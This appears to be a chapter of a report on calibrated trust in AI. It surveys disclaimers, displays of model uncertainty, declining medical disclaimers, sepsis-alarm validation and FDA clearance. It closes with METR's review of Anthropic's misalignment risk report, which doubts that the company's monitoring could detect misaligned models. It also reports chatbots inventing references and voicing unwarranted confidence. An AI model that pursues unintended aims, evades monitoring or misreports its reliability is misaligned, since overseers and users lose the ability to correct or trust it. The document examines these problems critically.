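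In its statement about the escape, OpenAI admitted a fault in its control of its models. The rating of Astra is more ambiguous, since a customer who wants a powerful model could read it as a recommendation. The pause makes both statements more believable because idle computers cost money, though outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for how much training had stopped. Neither statement would help a patient decide whether to believe ChatGPT about a rash.

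Warnings about jobs have the same double meaning. A prediction that AI will replace many office workers frightens those workers, but it may attract employers who want to cut their wage bills. TechRadar reports that AI leaders marketed the technology to executives on this basis. Ma notes that Amodei and Altman have since softened their warnings as their companies move toward going public. They may have learned something new about the economy or found that the old message no longer suited them. Listeners can't tell which, so they have less reason to rely on either the earlier warnings or the softer ones.

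In comments published by the AI Now Institute, the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf makes the related complaint that Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of the harm current AI can do, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) accuses the company of making pious claims about preventing an apocalypse while its stock market listing and the technology's speed bring one closer.

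The warnings may still be true. A company can profit from a true statement, and its engineers may be the first to see a real danger. Governments should investigate a warning about dangerous capabilities even if it sounds like an advertisement, because ignoring a true one could be disastrous. But such a warning doesn't count as candour about the product's faults. To check for candour, a reader can ask whether a customer who believed the warning would use the product less, or more carefully, for the task they had in mind.

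### How a seller could be candid

The best argument that sellers can be candid rests on self-interest, which is also why people doubt them. A company with a reliable product loses money when customers can't tell it from an unreliable one. If the company can prove its error rate, it has a reason to publish it, which puts pressure on rivals that haven't published theirs. A company with many products has another reason to be candid, because admitting that one of them is bad at something can make people more willing to believe what it says about the others. Some people who run AI companies may also want to tell the truth for its own sake, though outsiders can't observe that motive directly.

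To be believed about its product's faults, a company has to say something specific enough to be wrong, rather than something as vague as "We take safety seriously." Suppose it announced that its chatbot had given a dangerous dose in answer to 31 of 2,000 questions that hospital pharmacists had chosen. Patients could use that number, rivals could compare their own products with it, and the pharmacists could object if the company had miscounted.

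The company also has to commit to publishing before it knows the result. If it promises to publish results from the same test every three months, a missing report becomes a bad sign, and customers no longer have to guess whether a result exists. The promise is stronger if breaking it is expensive. A company can quietly abandon a voluntary policy when competition increases, but a contract that requires it to pay customers if it fails to publish would be harder to escape.

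Finally, someone outside the company has to be able to find what it left out. Readers of Apple's hypertension study, for example, still have to trust Apple's measurements. Anthropic's report of three incidents is specific and damaging to the company, but an independent reviewer could make it much more informative by looking for incidents it omitted. The reviewer would need access to records Anthropic controls, on terms that don't let the company veto the findings.

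## Whether warnings and stated uncertainty change what users do

A developer that wants people to know its product's limits can tell them while they are using it. The simplest way is a general disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", that is the same on every answer. Alternatively, the system can show how uncertain it is about each answer. A general disclaimer may lower trust in every answer, but unlike case-by-case uncertainty, it can't improve resolution, because it doesn't help users tell good answers from bad ones.

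Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get half of any set of them right. The user would follow every answer without a warning, but a warning persuades them to reject 20 answers and decide those questions alone.

| Warning | Correct chatbot answers among the 20 rejected | User's right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 |
| General disclaimer, so the user rejects 20 at random | 16 | 74 |
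| Weak flag on 20 doubtful answers | 12 | 78 |
| Strong flag on 20 doubtful answers | 8 | 82 |

The effect of each warning is:

change in right answers = answers rejected × (user's accuracy − chatbot's accuracy on those answers)

The weak flag carries information, since the chatbot is right on 60% of the flagged answers and 85% of the others. It still does harm, because the user's own answers are right even less often than the flagged ones. But if the user looked up the 20 answers in a source that was right 90% of the time, all three warnings would help, and even the general disclaimer would raise the total to 82. A warning is therefore much more useful if it makes people check an answer than if it only makes them doubt it.

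### Warnings that are the same on every answer

General warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to add but have the weakest and most mixed effects, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to AI advice that may be false. In one experiment it covers, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's advice about diagnoses. In another, drawing people's attention to sources made them more sceptical of AI in general but did not change how much particular false statements by an AI influenced them.

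Admitting AI's limits can make its text more persuasive. In the last of three experiments in *Always Check Important Information!*, scientific information written by AI seemed more credible to people when it came with a disclaimer about AI's limitations or one about its strengths, while a basic disclaimer made no difference. Readers may have taken the admission of limitations as a sign of honesty, which is a reasonable way to judge a company but weak evidence that a particular paragraph is true.

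Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a fixed disclaimer more strictly in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers. One group saw the plain advice, and the others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that only implied the answer.

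The three changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making participants rely less on all advice, good and bad. Only the disclaimer helped them judge better when to follow the AI, and only on the logic questions. Participants tended to gain more confidence when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen well.

A single false answer can also lower trust in all of a chatbot's answers. Ryser and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users and showed them an answer that ChatGPT had made up. One participant responded, "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This person had learned that some answers were false, but not which ones. Most users had already heard of hallucinations, and 49% said these had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. Whether either group was right depends on how much they had trusted ChatGPT before, and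 the survey did not compare that trust with ChatGPT's accuracy.

### Showing people a model's limitations

A more specific warning tells users what makes a system fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 418 British adults and an AI that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a skin cancer. For each photograph, participants saw a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how similar the image was to the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the result.

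The researchers gave five groups different introductions. The first saw no example predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same mole could greatly change the AI's prediction. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy, with a bonus for the 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best.

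People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions about 6 points *more*, on a 100-point scale, than people who saw no examples. Learning about the weakness may not be the reason, because a third group, which saw the same kinds of examples without the weakness, did not clearly differ from either group. The warning also affected how closely trust matched the AI's performance, but on only some of the six performance measures. It had no clear effect on general trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between participants.

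Trust also became no better calibrated with experience over the 15 cases. Ventura and colleagues found that the set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far their case-by-case trust was from the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. They conclude that experience matters more than what people are told beforehand. But part of that 31% may arise without any learning. If people trust every set at about 70 out of 100, those who happen to see a set where the AI does worse will be further from its accuracy. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself.

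Participants never had to decide whether a mole needed a doctor's attention, so the experiment measured trust, not reliance. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail have done better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of three kinds of task in which they helped people find the AI's errors and rely on it more appropriately. Such descriptions are useful if people can recognise the conditions they mention, such as a blurred photograph. Most people can't tell when a mole looks unlike those in the training data.

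### What language models know and what people think they know

Language models often have better information about their own accuracy than their answers convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They measured the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. In the main experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and judged how likely each answer was to be right.

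On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

People were more confident in GPT-3.5's answers when the explanations were long (median 115 words) than when they were short (median 34 words), but they were no better at telling which answers were right. A company that trains a chatbot to give longer answers might therefore increase trust in the chatbot without making it more accurate.

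Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", which strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

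However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across all the experiments, when participants rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Like the user with the weak flag, they had reason to doubt an answer but only their own knowledge to find a better one, and most knew little about the subjects.

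### Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty

Professionals have more knowledge of their own to rely on. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) asked 30 American pharmacists to check whether the pills in a bottle matched a reference picture. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles with an AI's advice and 100 without it. For half of the pharmacists, the advice came with a chart of 50 predictions about the pill. A narrow green bar meant the predictions agreed, and a spread of colours meant they didn't.

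| | AI approved the bottle | AI rejected the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Right pills (76 bottles) | 60 | 16 |
| Wrong pills (24 bottles) | 2 | 22 |

The AI was right in 82% of cases. Its approvals were right 97% of the time, but its rejections only 58%. After each bottle, the pharmacists learned whether the pills were correct and rated their trust in the AI.

Those who saw the chart trusted the AI more at the end. Their average trust over the whole task was also higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 70, but that difference could have been due to chance. The chart also made trust rise further when the AI rightly approved a bottle and fall further when the AI approved the wrong pills. The chart had shown high certainty in those last cases, so it gave no warning of the most dangerous mistakes.

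When the AI correctly rejected a bottle, trust rose among pharmacists without the chart and fell among those with it. In 16 of these 22 cases, the chart showed a spread of colours. The pharmacists seem to have trusted the AI less because it was unsure, even though it was right and its rejections really were less reliable than its approvals. A developer that measured only trust might conclude that it should hide the uncertainty.

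One pharmacist described slowing down on seeing red and yellow, as a useful warning should make people do. But Kim and colleagues didn't analyse whether the chart helped pharmacists catch more wrong pills. A single rating of the AI also can't show whether pharmacists trusted its approvals more than its rejections, as they should have. The trial of 72 physicians described earlier did measure performance, and cues about the accuracy of ChatGPT's advice improved diagnostic scores.

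### Explanations, sources and deciding first

Developers often add explanations in the hope that users will spot bad reasoning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested right and wrong answers with and without explanations and clickable sources, varying each separately. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Each explanation supported the answer given, even when it was wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but a more fluent model may produce fewer such contradictions.

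Sources worked better than explanations. They increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

A reference helps users check an answer only if the source exists. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT's references were made up, as were 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which even false or irrelevant references made people trust an answer until they checked them.

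Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite an experiment in which requirements like this reduced overreliance and could improve the joint result of person and AI. A radiologist who has already recorded a reading can compare it with the AI's instead of searching only where the AI points. Bo and colleagues had all participants answer first because they expected people to rely too much on the AI otherwise, so their results may understate overreliance in ordinary chatbot use.

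Users tend to dislike being slowed down. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research in which interventions that encouraged deliberation reduced overreliance but got worse ratings from users. Blanchard and colleagues describe people who, when choosing cars, preferred searching with a language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions. User satisfaction is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these designs.

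### When a model's confidence is worth stating

How much warnings on individual answers help depends on how well the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time and says "I'm 80% sure" on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users learn no more from this than from a general disclaimer stating its accuracy. Confidence that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones is worse, since it leads users to check the right answers instead of the wrong ones.

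Steyvers and colleagues found useful information in the models' internal probabilities, but most users see only the text. Blanchard and colleagues think an organisation's chatbot is unlikely to highlight its own doubtful words unprompted. Chatbots' stated confidence was still unreliable in 2026. In the psychiatric cases described earlier, leading chatbots reported high confidence even when they underestimated an emergency.

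Products also differ. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, published in August 2026, examined 40 answers about straightening teeth from each of four chatbots.

| Chatbot | Answers that raised a safety concern | Of these, answers with overconfident wording |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 2 |
| Claude | 8 | 3 |
| Copilot | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini | 25 | 19 |

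Gemini's unsafe answers often sounded too sure, but Copilot's did not, even though Copilot gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as ChatGPT. A user who distrusted bold claims could catch some of Gemini's errors but would miss Copilot's. The counts don't show how confident the safe answers sounded, so we can't tell whether tone distinguished good advice from bad in any of the four chatbots.

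### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots seem to have largely stopped warning users that they are not qualified to give medical advice. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put each of 500 medical questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers stating that the AI was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models.

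One model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety, where a wrong dose could be dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks too low, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash alone included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the image type, and the separate results for the four 2025 models average about 10%. The decline is clearer in successive versions of GPT-4o, which gave disclaimers on 11.7% of mammograms in May 2024, 1.7% in August and none in November.

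Newer studies have found far more warnings, partly because they counted different things. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues left out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also counted such advice in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which tested ten models on back pain. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested three models on children's hip X-rays and counted statements that the AI could not give medical advice or a diagnosis.

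| Study | What the models answered | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Medical questions, 2025 models | Saying the AI is not a medical professional | 0.97% |
| Reis and colleagues | Patients' questions, July 2025 | Advice to see a professional | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Questions about back pain, November 2025 | Any medical disclaimer, including advice to see a doctor | 82.8% |
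| Zhang and colleagues | Back pain cases with scans, November 2025 | The same | 28% |
| *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* | Hip X-rays, GPT-4o only | Saying the AI can't give medical advice or a diagnosis | 96.9% |

In some tests, AI answers now rarely include "I am not a doctor" but still often include "see a doctor." Advice to see a doctor is potentially more useful because it can vary with the case. In Reis and colleagues' study, only 15 of the 213 answers that recommended urgent care went to patients with low-urgency questions. But 74% to 89% of answers, depending on the model, unconditionally recommended seeing a professional, although 34% of the questions were mild enough for self-care or a later visit. Patients who hear the same advice nearly every time may start to ignore it.

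One explanation for the decline is that the models improved and needed fewer warnings. Sharma and colleagues found fewer disclaimers from models that interpreted images more accurately. But newer models tend to be more accurate, so anything else that reduced disclaimers over the same years would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues' results also count against this explanation. The models gave fewer disclaimers on scans, which they read poorly, than on written questions, where 88% of their recommendations were correct. However, the comparison used only five cases with scans, and the researchers had chosen difficult ones.

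The other explanation is commercial, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that fluent conversation and user engagement may take priority over disclaimers. This is plausible because people give lower ratings to designs that slow them down, but the researchers had no access to the companies' decisions. Developers might also have removed the disclaimers because they thought them ineffective, and the experiments partly support that view for the most general disclaimers. A company could help settle the matter by publishing the results of its own tests of removing a warning, including whether users asked fewer follow-up questions, checked fewer answers or stayed longer.

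Losing a disclaimer that most people ignored may have done little harm. But Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, so the loss may have mattered for some patients.

### Training and education

Training could in principle teach people to recognise a system's weak points before they encounter them. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, propose that schools make calibrated trust an explicit aim. In their example, pupils sort animal cards, draw their rules as a decision tree, turn the tree into a program, and explain why the program makes mistakes. They don't report a trial of whether this improves calibration.

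Current teaching rarely goes that far. Haritz and colleagues describe a review of 126 school activities about machine learning, in which nearly 60% of the entries on supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) only had pupils use a system, press buttons or run a finished model. They also cite research suggesting that people who know more about AI tend to trust opaque systems less, while people who see more practical value in AI tend to rely on it more. Education could therefore raise or lower trust without improving resolution.

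Knowing about AI's faults in general doesn't seem to be enough to change what users do. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 82% of users knew about hallucinations, but the researchers also cite a worldwide survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The Pakistani physicians described earlier had taken an AI course, which may have helped somewhat, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

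The better results come from narrower lessons, such as the descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. *Is That Clear?* also mentions a study in which users got better at spotting false claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answers. But lessons about a model's particular weaknesses go out of date when the developer changes the model. A nurse who learned that last year's chatbot was bad at drug doses might keep distrusting a version that had improved, or miss a new weakness in something it used to do well.

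## Independent testing, approval and monitoring

Lessons and warnings about an AI system's weak points are only as reliable as the tests that found them, and most users can't run such tests. The best substitute is external validation, in which people other than the developer test the system on data the developer didn't choose.

### What makes an outside verdict informative

An outside assessment is informative only if a worse product would have done worse. Testers need access to the system and to the cases it got wrong, and enough knowledge of the field to notice when a test is too easy. Their income shouldn't depend on the result. They need to be free to publish bad results and to test again when the system changes.

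Testers' freedom to publish matters even if every tester is honest. In the earlier example, an outside test passed 95% of reliable products and 20% of unreliable ones, so a pass raised the chance that a product was reliable from 50% to about 83%. Suppose a company can hire five such testers and withhold every failing result. If the testers err independently, an unreliable product has a 67% chance of at least one pass, and a reliable product is almost certain to get one. A published pass then raises the chance that the product is reliable only to about 60%.

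Testers also have to test a product again when it is used in new places, even if the software stays the same. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes an algorithm that looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. It detected 87% of cases in its validation study but only 60% to 80% in public clinics in northern India, partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures.

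### Epic's sepsis alarm

A developer's figures can be far from an outsider's, as they were for the Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital alarm that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, reported that the model had a 76% to 83% chance of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing would score 50%. In 2021, researchers including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh measured 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

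Singh gave two reasons for the difference. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis as the time when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics.

The second choice made the test too easy. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the model, which used antibiotics as one of its inputs, raises its score at 12:15. A test that counts this as a success credits the model with identifying a case the doctor had already suspected. The Michigan researchers removed such late scores and found that the model had flagged only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

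Mirugwe describes a later test with the same pattern. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 53% when the test counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. A company can therefore publish an accurate figure that misleads a hospital, because the hospital wants to catch the cases its doctors are missing. The Michigan team could discover this because it worked at a hospital that ran the model, so it had both the model's scores and the patients' records.

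One external test can't show how well a tool works everywhere. Scores for Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 47% to 83% across external validations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own patients' records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. This time the outside scores, 82% to 92%, were in line with the 83% to 86% Epic had reported from its own tests. The new version did better than the old one at all four health systems in the study.

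| Health system | Score | Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The sepsis model rates each patient's risk from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the rating that triggers an alert. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model also makes no reliable prediction in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis patients from the test, so a hospital that expected the model to cover every patient would overtrust it.

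The study counted only sepsis patients whom doctors had tested and treated, so it left out those whom everyone missed. It also didn't measure whether the alarm saved lives.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported bad results for the first version, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used it and 95 used the new one. Some of those still using the first version may have found that it worked well enough locally, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

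### The Johns Hopkins alarm

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, with help from nurses and intensive care doctors. Scientific American reported that about 2,000 clinicians at five sites had used it over two years, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. Morning Consult's respondents read that this system had cut sepsis deaths by about 20%.

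The study behind that number supports a weaker claim. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) looked at sepsis patients whom the alarm had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 18.7% lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. The alarm had flagged both groups, so the study did not compare hospitals with and without it.

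A useless alarm could produce a similar result. Suppose well-staffed wards confirm alerts quickly and lose 14% of their sepsis patients, while overstretched wards confirm them late and lose 17%. The death rate would be about 18% lower after quick confirmation, even if the alarm helped nobody. The real alarm may well save lives, since early treatment matters in sepsis, but a randomised trial would be much better evidence. The study also came from the university that developed the alarm, so it was not external validation.

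Few studies of sepsis alarms look at what happens to patients. Only three of the 11 studies reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did. One was a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had an AI alarm, compared with about 60% under standard care.

### From the study to the hospital

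Evidence about the Johns Hopkins alarm became weaker or less clear on its way to hospitals. 24x7, a trade magazine, repeated a university press release that said the system "has reduced" hospital deaths by nearly 20%. That wording presents a difference between two groups of flagged patients as an effect of the alarm.

Bayesian Health, which sells the alarm, then applied to the FDA with a different study. It covered 7,732 visits to four hospitals and measured how well the alarm detected sepsis, not whether patients lived. Physicians reviewed every possible case of sepsis, which is better than relying on billing codes.

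The company had set a target in advance that required the alarm to catch enough sepsis cases for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 80%. The alarm missed this target, catching 185 of 233 cases (79.4%, with an interval of 74.2% to 84.6%), but it met the matching target for patients without sepsis. The FDA cleared it in April 2026 on the "totality" of its performance, including the accuracy of individual alerts, only 11.7% of which were correct.

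That figure is almost the same as the 12% for Epic's first model, but the two alarms are far from equally good.

| | Epic's first model | Johns Hopkins alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported the test | University of Michigan | Bayesian Health, the seller |
| Hospital visits | 38,455 | 7,732 |
| Visits that involved sepsis | 7% | 3% |
| Sepsis cases the alarm caught | 33% | 79% |
| Visits without sepsis that it flagged | 17% | 10% |
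| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 12% | 19% |

The 11.7% is based on individual alerts, and one patient can have several, while the table includes each visit only once. Sepsis was also rarer in the test of the Johns Hopkins alarm. If 7% of the visits in that test had involved sepsis, about 35% of the flagged visits would have involved sepsis.

However, Bayesian Health's test was easier in one respect, because it counted an alert as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. An alert is no help once the doctor has already diagnosed sepsis, and counting late alerts is partly why Epic's figures looked so good. The published summary gives no separate catch rate for alerts that came before a doctor suspected sepsis.

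According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, Bayesian Health officials advertise the product as the first FDA-cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it. One executive said that "missing a single case is catastrophic", but the alarm missed 48 cases in the company's own study. Bayesian Health (2026) described the clearance as "regulatory validation", which is too favorable because the product failed one of its two main targets.

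Clearance could also give hospitals a financial reason to install the alarm, whatever their doctors think of it. Medical Device Network reported that clearance could help the company qualify for an extra Medicare payment, due to begin in October 2026.

The company plans to monitor the alarm's performance once hospitals use it, investigate any decline and tell users. This is valuable because patients and hospital routines change. But the company would be checking its own product, and the summary doesn't mention any outside body that would verify or publish the results.

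Still, without the FDA's process, the public might never have learned that the alarm missed its target or that about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

### How the FDA treats AI devices and chatbots

Like Apple's hypertension feature, the sepsis alarm reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which is for devices "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. The device it was compared with estimates the risk of sepsis once, for patients whose doctors already suspect it and have ordered a blood culture, while the new alarm monitors every adult patient continuously. The FDA accepted that this difference raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and took into account that sepsis is rarer among patients whose doctors don't already suspect it.

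Mirugwe reports that 96.4% of AI devices in the US came through this route without evidence from clinical trials. In *Early recalls and clinical validation gaps in artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that 60 of the 950 devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 were later recalled, mostly for diagnostic errors, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

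Early recalls suggest that some faults were there from the start, and that testing on real patients could have found them. To judge whether clinical validation reduces recalls, researchers need to compare the recall rates of devices with and without it. Showing that most recalled devices lacked clinical trials would prove little, because if 96% of all devices lack them, about 58 of every 60 recalled devices would too, even if trials made no difference. Faults that nobody notices also don't lead to recalls, so a device may have avoided a recall only because nobody has checked it.

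General-purpose chatbots largely fall outside this process. US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, so a company can avoid review by offering only general health information. Yet many people ask chatbots whether they need a doctor. Ramaswamy and colleagues could test ChatGPT Health's advice on emergencies only after OpenAI had launched it.

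### Labels and hospitals' own tests

A product label could help hospitals by stating how often a tool is right, for which patients, and who measured it. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, has drawn up a template for such labels. But a label's accuracy depends on the testing behind it. Epic's model already came with an information sheet, and the Michigan team later contradicted the sheet's figures.

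According to Mirugwe, a review covering ten years found that the makers of fewer than 30% of authorised AI devices disclosed which groups of people the training data came from. Without that information, a hospital can't tell whether a device was trained on data from patients like its own.

Hospitals can test a tool themselves, but small hospitals see too few cases to judge it well. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis patients a year and its alarm catches 40. The alarm's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, so the hospital couldn't tell a good alarm from a mediocre one. An assurance scheme, in which an outside body helps hospitals check their tools, could solve this by combining hospitals' results. The 2026 study of Epic's model shows this can be done. Each of the four health systems ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the researchers compared the results without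 any patient data leaving the hospital.

### The cost of slow approval

A serious argument for faster approval is that patients may die avoidably while a tool is under review. The FDA received Bayesian Health's application on 6 March 2025 and took almost 14 months to decide, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* reports that sepsis alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies of emergency departments. If the alerts caused that difference, and 14% of patients would die without them, there would be about 27 avoidable deaths among every 1,000 patients treated without an alert.

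This is a reason to test tools quickly, but not to skip the test. Nobody could have known in advance whether a new alarm would help, and hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first model without a long wait. Hospitals had also been using the Johns Hopkins alarm for years, so the FDA's review didn't keep it from all patients.

Hospitals can shorten the wait by running a new tool silently. The software makes predictions about current patients that nobody sees at the time, and researchers later compare those predictions with what happened. A silent test can't show how doctors would respond to the alerts, but it would have exposed the weakness of Epic's first model before anyone relied on it. Silent testing is harder once a hospital depends on an alarm. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of Epic's model this way, but the hospitals needed a working alarm.

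### When approval causes overtrust

Approval can lead people to trust a product too much. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, call the judgements behind approval "institutional proxies for trust". People need such proxies because a patient can't review a study of 7,732 hospital visits. But clearance is a yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't show how reliable a product is. A nurse who assumed that most of this alarm's alerts were right because it had been cleared would overestimate the true share by at least 38 percentage points.

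The FDA's clearance letter to Bayesian Health cited a rule against presenting this kind of clearance as official approval. The rule applies to companies but not journalists, and 24x7 described the FDA as "approving" the system in its headline. People who judge a system by its certificate, one of the cues Schlicker and colleagues describe, also have no way to notice when the certificate is out of date.

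The alert could display how often such alerts are right, for example about 12 times in 100, which would be better than withholding approval from useful tools. Hospitals could also tell staff afterwards which patients had sepsis. Sagona and colleagues describe emergency doctors who said they would trust a sepsis alarm more if they heard about cases it had caught and they had missed. For their trust to be calibrated, they would also need to hear about cases they had caught without the alarm.

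### METR's reviews of Anthropic

There is no single task on which to test a general-purpose model, and the developer controls most of the evidence about how the model behaves. METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an outside organization can learn when the company gives it access.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident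 that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had read a fuller version of the report than the public had. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the published report could therefore have become too confident in that monitoring, with no way of knowing it.

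METR called this review "relatively lightweight". In November it published a second assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, after seeing far more of the company's data.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
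| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Greater access let METR check more, but it could show readers less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redacted material could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and to state when they depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

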